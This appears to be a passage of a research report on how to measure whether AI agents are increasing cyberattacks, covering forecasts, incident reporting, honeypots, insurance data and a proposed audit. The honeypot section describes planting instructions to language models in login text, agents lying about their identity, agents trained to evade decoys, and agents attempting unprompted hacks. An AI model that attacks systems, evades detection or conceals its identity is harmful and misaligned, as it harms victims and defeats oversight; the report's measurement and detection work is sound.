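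The reports aren't fully independent, however, because the FBI's alert relies partly on research by security companies, and agencies in allied countries share information. The reports also cover different things. Britain's NCSC describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks, Japan counts breaches whether or not AI was involved, and the European Commission reported one incident. Japan's breach counts and Britain's findings about AI would be much more persuasive if they came from the same country.

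Responders can recognise Artex because it is noisy, which biases the count of AI attacks towards noisy tools. They will miss attackers who use AI quietly, for example to write code on their own machines. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If so, the number of recognised AI attacks could fall while AI use grows.

Noisy AI agents can also make attacks seem to increase when they haven't. Suppose victims notice 30 percent of intrusions by careful humans and 90 percent of intrusions by noisy agents. Out of 1,000 intrusions, victims would notice 300 if humans carried out all of them and 600 if agents carried out half. This wouldn't explain a rise in leaks that came to light because the stolen data appeared for sale, since victims would have learned of those anyway.

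### More attempts or more successes

The NCSC's account suggests that attackers are making more attempts, but not more sophisticated ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency lists speed, thorough searching, quick learning from failure and low cost as benefits. It calls this "an uplift in capability", but Google DeepMind's researchers would probably call most of it throughput uplift. The account is also close to the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems.

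Whether the success rate rises depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose that each check for a weakness has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way in. A human who makes 20 checks per company before moving on will get into about 2 percent of companies. An agent that makes 500 checks will get into about 39 percent, if the checks are independent:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The success rate per check is the same in both cases, but the success rate per company is about 20 times as high. Tools with no new techniques could cause many more breaches this way. Two analysts could therefore look at the same logs and disagree about whether AI had made attackers more successful.

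The real benefit to attackers would be smaller if defenders reacted. An agent making 500 checks is easier to notice than a person making 20, and in at least one case described by the FBI, security software blocked the agents' attempts to spread through a network. But an attack that takes under three hours leaves people little time to respond, so the extra activity mainly helps companies whose defences act automatically.

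AI may also have brought forward breaches that would have happened later. The NCSC notes that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, can now be found in minutes. If 10,000 companies had an old weakness of this kind, and attackers found 1 percent of the still-vulnerable companies each month, there would be 100 breaches in the first month. If agents raised that to 10 percent, there would be 1,000 breaches in the first month but only about 390 in the tenth, provided that victims fixed the weakness and no other companies became vulnerable. A forecaster who expected 1,000 breaches every month would predict 12,000 in a year, which is more than the number of vulnerable companies.

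New weaknesses also appear, and the surge in published flaws that Beazley Security describes suggests that companies may be falling further behind. If so, attacks may not decline. Japan's winter counts should give an early indication, especially if the regulator separates new break-ins from old ones that companies have only just discovered.

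## Data that would let forecasters trust claims about AI and attacks

The attacks reported in autumn 2026 appear to match a forecast by Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the agency wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known software flaws by 2027. This would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. On the British government's scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent.

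### A forecast that nobody can score

The forecast may well be right, but nobody can score it, because the NCSC left out most of what a scorer would need.

| | In the NCSC's forecast | What a scorer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Attackers' "capability" and the "volume of attacks" | Break-ins per 1,000 organisations through flaws whose fix had been out for at least 30 days |
| Baseline | None | The same rate for 2024 |
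| Data source | None | A named dataset with the same contributors every year |
| Date | "By 2027" | 31 December 2026, or 31 December 2027 |

Without an agreed measure, people can choose the evidence that suits them. Someone who thinks the forecast came true can cite Verizon, where the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose to 31 percent, while someone who disagrees can cite Sophos, where the share reported by ransomware victims fell to 18 percent. Both figures are shares, so neither shows whether the number of attacks rose.

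The part about capability is almost certain to be true, because AI would only have to make a few attackers slightly better. The part about volume is harder to satisfy than it looks, because volume must rise and AI must be the cause. The surge in published flaws in 2026 could have caused the rise by itself.

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 95 percent forecast scores 0.0025 if the event happens and about 0.90 if it doesn't, so when people disagree about whether it happened, the score depends heavily on how the disagreement is settled.

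In the same assessment, the NCSC made a more testable claim, that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. This claim has a measure and a rough baseline, but testing it still requires a data source and a rule for which flaws to include, because the average for all exploited flaws could change very differently from the average for the famous ones.

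The NCSC also judged that fully automated, end-to-end "advanced" attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027. AISI's tests on the Zero Energy network might count against that forecast, but the network was simulated and had no human defenders. The Artex attacks were real, but they mostly exploited old weaknesses and may not count as advanced. Two people scoring the forecast could disagree even if they knew every detail of both cases.

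The NCSC wrote the assessment to get organisations to prepare, and it used a published probability scale, which most security companies don't do. But a probability can help readers judge a forecaster's record only if somebody can later establish what happened.

### Where better data could come from

Several proposals would fill part of the gap.

| Source | What it could measure | Who would run it | Status | Main weakness |
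|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Serious incidents per organisation | CISA in the US, national authorities in the EU | US rule pending, EU duties in force | Victims must report before they know much |
| Statistics bureau | National rates under fixed definitions | US Commerce Department | Proposed in 2020, no law as of 2024 | Needs legislation and years of work |
| Decoy systems | Attempts by AI agents, including failures | Researchers and security companies | Research projects | Agents can learn to avoid decoys |
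| Insurance claims | Claims per policy, loss per claim | Insurers | Some publish their own rates | Insurers change whom they cover |
| Shared misuse database | Links between AI misuse and attacks | AI developers and threat intelligence teams | A recommendation | Developers can't see open models |
| Repeated uplift trials | Results with and without AI | Research institutes | Mostly one-off trials | Can't show how many people will attack |

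### Mandatory incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law, will require organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November.

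PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate that the proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations. For a forecaster, that number is the most attractive part of the law because it can be used to calculate rates. If 3,000 of those organisations reported a break-in through an old flaw in one year and 4,500 did so in the next, the rate would have risen from 9.5 to 14.2 per 1,000. The final number may be lower, because many companies have asked for a narrower rule. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought that CISA's June meetings offered clues about what it might change.

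The reports may not contain anything about AI. On 9 November, CISA introduced a new form for voluntary reports, which federal civilian agencies also use for their compulsory ones. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that organisations state whether the incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and describe what they saw using ATT&CK terms. Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI. CISA's announcement leaves open whether the agency will use this form for CIRCIA reports.

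Asking victims what evidence of AI the investigators found, such as files left by an agent or connections to a model provider, would be better than asking "Did the attackers use AI?", which would collect the same guesses as the ransomware surveys. The question should come a month or two after the break-in is discovered, because three days after discovery most victims are still trying to get the intruder out. It would also need "we didn't look" as a possible answer, so that incidents nobody examined aren't counted as incidents without AI.

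The EU's reporting timetable suits this better. Under its NIS2 directive, covered organisations send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month that gives the likely type of threat or root cause. The directive doesn't require these reports to mention AI use. But national authorities already send anonymised summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months, so adding a field on AI use to the final report could eventually produce EU-wide figures. Countries would have to agree on the field's wording, and they already apply the directive differently.

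Neither system collects ordinary failed attempts, so neither can provide an attack success rate. The number of US reports will also jump when the rule takes effect, whatever attackers do, so the first year can serve only as a baseline.

### A bureau of cyber statistics

In 2020, the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to rethink the country's cyber defences, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. Nextgov's *Solarium Cyber Report Recommends New Government Structures, Major Policy Overhauls* (2020) reports that the bureau would be part of the Commerce Department and would work with NIST to decide what to measure.

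The main benefit of a Bureau of Cyber Statistics would be consistent definitions from year to year, applied by people with nothing to sell. The bureau could recalculate old figures whenever it changed a category, which Verizon does only sometimes. It could also count incidents, survey a random sample of victims, and investigate when the two results differed. The Commission wanted the bureau to have both funding and legal authority to gather data, according to *Guiding principles for a “Bureau of Cyber Statistics”* (Clark and claffy, 2021). That authority matters more than which department hosts the bureau, because if companies can refuse to answer, its data will have the same selection bias as everyone else's.

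The R Street Institute (2021), a US think tank, points out that many aspects of security are qualitative and hard to quantify. This is a good objection to a national "security score" but a much weaker one to counting break-ins. Politics has been the bigger obstacle to a cyber statistics bureau. Inside Cybersecurity's *Congressional Research Service report finds attributes, hurdles in establishing cyber statistics bureau* (2024) describes resistance from some lawmakers four years after the bureau was proposed. Even if Congress approved it now, the bureau would need at least two years of data before it could report a trend.

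### Decoys that record failed attacks

A honeypot is a decoy machine that researchers put on the internet for attackers to find. It has no real users, so nearly everything it records is an attack or a scan, including the failed attacks that victims never report.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built decoys to recognise AI agents. They hid instructions to language models in the text that an intruder sees, for example when logging in. An ordinary script ignores these instructions, but an agent may obey them. A curious human may obey them too but needs longer to read and type, so Reworr and Volkov also checked whether replies came within about 1.7 seconds. In roughly three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents.

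A post about the project, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, divides 8 sessions flagged as AI by 8 million interactions to get an AI share of about 0.0001 percent of attacks. But a session can contain many interactions. If the average were ten, the share of sessions would be ten times as high. At least one of the 8 was probably a person, since the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. And a detector that raised one false alarm per million interactions would produce about 8 detections even if no AI agent had visited.

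The result is also old, and repeating the method today could produce a lower count even if the number of agents had risen, because newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that offer something an attacker wants, such as login keys, but release it only to a visitor that names the model it runs on and writes a few routine work records. Software then compares the writing with samples from known models. In laboratory tests with 15 models, using the stated name and writing style together identified the right model about 90 percent of the time.

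The names that models give for themselves are not always accurate. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at least once to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that is no longer available, and 18 percent of all the names given belonged to retired models. A tally of these names would therefore give a misleading picture of which AI products criminals prefer. When the researchers told agents to lie about their identity, the names became uninformative, but the writing style still helped identify the model.

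The 90 percent figure comes from choosing among known models when the attacker is certainly an agent. To estimate how many attackers use AI, a decoy first has to separate agents from ordinary scripts, and it can mistake either for the other. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots testing stolen passwords posed as AI agents in 414,210 visits to one online marketplace, while a real agent posed as a desktop browser.

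A real agent isn't always run by a criminal, either. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that agents had tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. They linked at least some of the agents' activity to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI. A decoy would correctly record such agents as AI attackers, but forecasters couldn't use those records to learn how criminals use AI.

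Attackers can also train their agents to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97 percent of open-source decoys when its instructions included tips on spotting them, compared with 19 percent without the tips. If agents avoid decoys and simple scripts don't, data from decoys will understate AI's share of attacks.

Even so, decoys are the cheapest way to measure attempts, and researchers could use them to test the NCSC's forecast fairly directly. They could set up 200 identical decoys, give a random half of them old unpatched flaws, and publish the number of attempts on each half every month. The decoys could not measure how often attacks on real companies succeed, because the researchers decide how easy a decoy is to break into.

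### Insurance claims

An insurer knows how many customers could have made a claim, so it can calculate a claims rate. If 100,000 policies lead to 1,500 claims in a year, the rate is 1.5 percent. The 38 percent rise in ransomware incidents reported by Beazley Security would be much more informative if it came with the number of clients. Insurers also pay for much of the damage, so they have better figures than most on the loss per successful attack.

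Many insurers scan a customer's systems from the outside before selling a policy. They could compare claims from customers with a known unpatched flaw to claims from customers without one, and see whether the gap widened as AI tools spread.

But insurers try hard to avoid risky customers, which distorts trends in their claims data. For example, an insurer might have 50,000 careless customers with a 3 percent claims rate and 50,000 careful ones with a 1 percent rate, for an average of 2 percent. The next year, it drops the careless half, and more effective attacks raise the careful customers' rate to 1.5 percent. The insurer's average falls from 2 to 1.5 percent even though attacks have become more effective. Publishing the rate for customers insured in both years would fix this. The data would still leave out losses too small to claim for and the many small firms with no cyber insurance.

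Several insurers already publish claims rates, each for its own customers and with its own definitions. Claims probably measure total harm better than they measure AI's role in it, because claims handlers are little better placed than victims to know whether an attacker used AI.

### Matching misuse records to attacks

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial of novice hackers, recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity.

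Such a database could reveal more than the cases in it. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two lists of attacks. If developers know of 200 AI-assisted break-ins, investigators know of 150, and 30 are on both lists, then:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless attackers are easier for everyone to catch, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Attackers who run open models never appear on the developers' list, but that wouldn't bias the estimate if investigators recognised their attacks as often as the rest. If investigators recognise them more often, as they may with a tool as noisy as Artex, the estimate will be too high.

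The database would have to include cases without a match. Matched cases alone would show only that some misuse leads to attacks, which is already known.

Outsiders have recently come closer to seeing the developers' half of the data. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors with agreed areas of work (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It isn't clear whether either arrangement covers records of misuse. That seems more plausible at Anthropic, where the access is broader, while OpenAI might have to add the task to an assessor's agreement.

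Assessors could start with Anthropic's report that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent within a year. Better detection could explain the entire rise. An assessor could randomly select 100 accounts from each half of the year and have people rescore them using one version of the scoring system, without knowing the dates. With samples of that size, a difference of 23 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points, small enough to distinguish the reported rise from no change. If the rise disappeared, a change in scoring probably caused it. If it remained, the assessor would still need to check how Anthropic had found the accounts in each half.

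### Trials for each new generation of models

Aguirre and colleagues also want researchers to standardise uplift benchmarks and regulators to make developers report how much uplift their models provide. Developers would probably publish faster than RAND did. But they have a stake in the outcome, so an outside institute should at least choose the tasks and hold the control group's results.

A regular series would also let forecasters test whether trial results predict real attacks. RAND's two studies suggest that the help available to novices increased enormously between 2025 and early 2026. If break-ins by unskilled attackers rise within a year or two of that increase, forecasters should pay more attention to the next one. If break-ins don't rise, something other than skill is holding these attackers back, and forecasters should give trial results less weight.

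### A random sample of 246 break-ins

None of these proposals would directly measure how often attackers use AI when they succeed. A fairly small audit could. A regulator that already receives breach reports would draw some at random, and independent incident responders would examine the victims' logs and files. If the true share is around 20 percent and the aim is to estimate it to within 5 points either way, the number of incidents needed is:

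1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

The number is about the same for a country with 5,000 break-ins a year as for one with 50,000. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 points would take about 980.

The responders need a definition that doesn't depend on guesswork. They could count an incident only if they find direct evidence that an AI agent sent commands or requests to the victim's systems. Using a chatbot to polish an email wouldn't count, and neither would using a model to write malware on the attacker's own computer. This definition leaves out a lot of AI use, but responders have some hope of seeing the use it covers.

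They should also record the evidence for each step of the attack chain. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports of AI-assisted attacks and found that most disclose only the final damage, not how the attack proceeded, so readers can't tell what AI contributed.

Several things would go wrong in practice, and a good design would plan for them.

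Some victims will have no usable logs. If responders can examine only 197 of the 246 incidents and find AI agents in 39 of those they examine, the share is 20 percent. The share in the full sample could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the other 49 incidents involved an agent, to 36 percent, if all of them did. The report should give that range as well as the 20 percent.

Responders will also make mistakes. To find out how many, the organisers could stage break-ins on test networks, some with AI agents and some with ordinary scripts, and slip the resulting files in among the real ones. They could then correct the result:

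true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If responders recognise 70 percent of the staged agent attacks and wrongly see an agent in 5 percent of the others, a reported 20 percent share of agent attacks should be corrected to about 23 percent. The correction also widens the margin of error from 5 percentage points to almost 8. Reducing the margin to 5 again would take about 580 incidents, and more if the error rates are uncertain.

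The sample should count separate break-ins, not reports, because one attack on a supplier can lead to hundreds of reports. A single audit can't show a trend. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent between two years would require about 290 incidents from each year, before allowing for responders' mistakes.

### A question the audit could settle

Japan would be a good place to start, because companies there must report breaches and the regulator already publishes monthly counts. If it commissioned an audit, forecasters could answer this question in advance:

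*Independent responders will examine a random sample of at least 246 separate break-ins that companies reported to Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission between 1 April and 30 September 2027. In what share of the incidents they can assess will they find direct evidence that an AI agent sent commands or requests to the victim's systems: under 10 percent, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, or 40 and above? A result exactly on a boundary counts in the higher range. The uncorrected figure in the published report decides the answer. The question is void if the report isn't out by 31 March 2028, or if the responders could assess fewer than 80 percent of the sample.*

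Ranges are better than a single threshold here. If the question were whether the share would reach 20 percent, and the true share were 20 percent, the answer would depend largely on sampling error.

The audit should also cover the same months of 2025, before Artex existed, to provide a baseline. It would have to start soon, since many companies delete their logs after a few months.

The answer would establish how common AI agents are in successful attacks, but not how many attacks they add. Forecasters could learn much more about that if they also knew the total number of break-ins. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 break-ins in the first year, 50 of them by agents. In the second year, agents carry out 300. If the total is still 1,000, other attacks have fallen from 950 to 700, and it looks as though attackers have mostly switched tools. If the total is 1,250, other attacks are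 unchanged at 950, and the agents' attacks look like additional ones. Other causes could still produce either pattern.

### Cost, confidentiality and hidden AI use

If each incident took 20 hours to review at $300 an hour (both guesses), the basic audit would cost about $1.5 million, less than the $1.9 million biology trial. Cost is a much stronger objection to mandatory reporting. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, lists duplicated reporting duties and the burden of compliance among the issues companies might still raise with the White House. CISA estimates that its current form takes only 30 minutes, but a company with several regulators may have to describe the same attack several times. A form shared by the regulators would avoid most of this repetition.

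Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a victim may fear lawsuits or embarrassment and the responders would need its most sensitive logs. The results can be published without company names, and US law can already protect reports to CISA from disclosure. But if victims can refuse, those with the most to hide probably will, and the sample will no longer be random. So the regulator needs the power to require cooperation, and companies need a firm promise that it won't use the findings to punish them. Regulators whose main job is enforcement may not want to make that promise, which is an argument for giving the work to a statistics bureau.

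The most serious threat to the audit is that attackers try to hide their AI use. The organisers could update the staged break-ins every year with the latest concealment methods and measure the detection rate again, but this works only while responders can still detect AI use in a fair number of cases. If the detection rate fell to 10 percent and false alarms stayed at 5 percent, a reported share of 6 percent would imply a true share of 20 percent and a reported share of 7 percent would imply 40 percent, so one or two mistaken files could double the estimate.

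Forecasters should therefore also follow measures that don't require anyone to recognise AI: break-ins per 1,000 organisations, the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation, and insured losses per policy. A company that receives a ransom demand knows it was attacked, even if the attackers disguised an AI agent as an ordinary script. These measures will show whether attacks or losses are rising, but they won't identify the cause.

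### Checking a new claim

Until better data exists, a reader can test most claims about AI and attacks with a few questions.

- What exactly did someone count: attacks, victims, accounts, techniques or clicks?
- What is the denominator, and does it include failed attempts?
- Who decided that AI was involved, and what evidence did they have?
- Could the number have changed because of better detection, new customers or a new definition?
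- What would the same attackers have managed without AI?
- Is this a new measurement, or a repetition of an old one?
- Which models did it involve, and have better ones come out since?

In a typical case, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet, describes an intruder who stole data from 24 security management servers. It says it believes that "like most modern attacks" this one used language models and agents to scan for weaknesses. Its account of the theft is specific and probably reliable, but it had observed a person typing commands and only inferred the use of AI. It also gives no count to support "most modern attacks." A forecaster should update on the theft but not on the claims about AI use.
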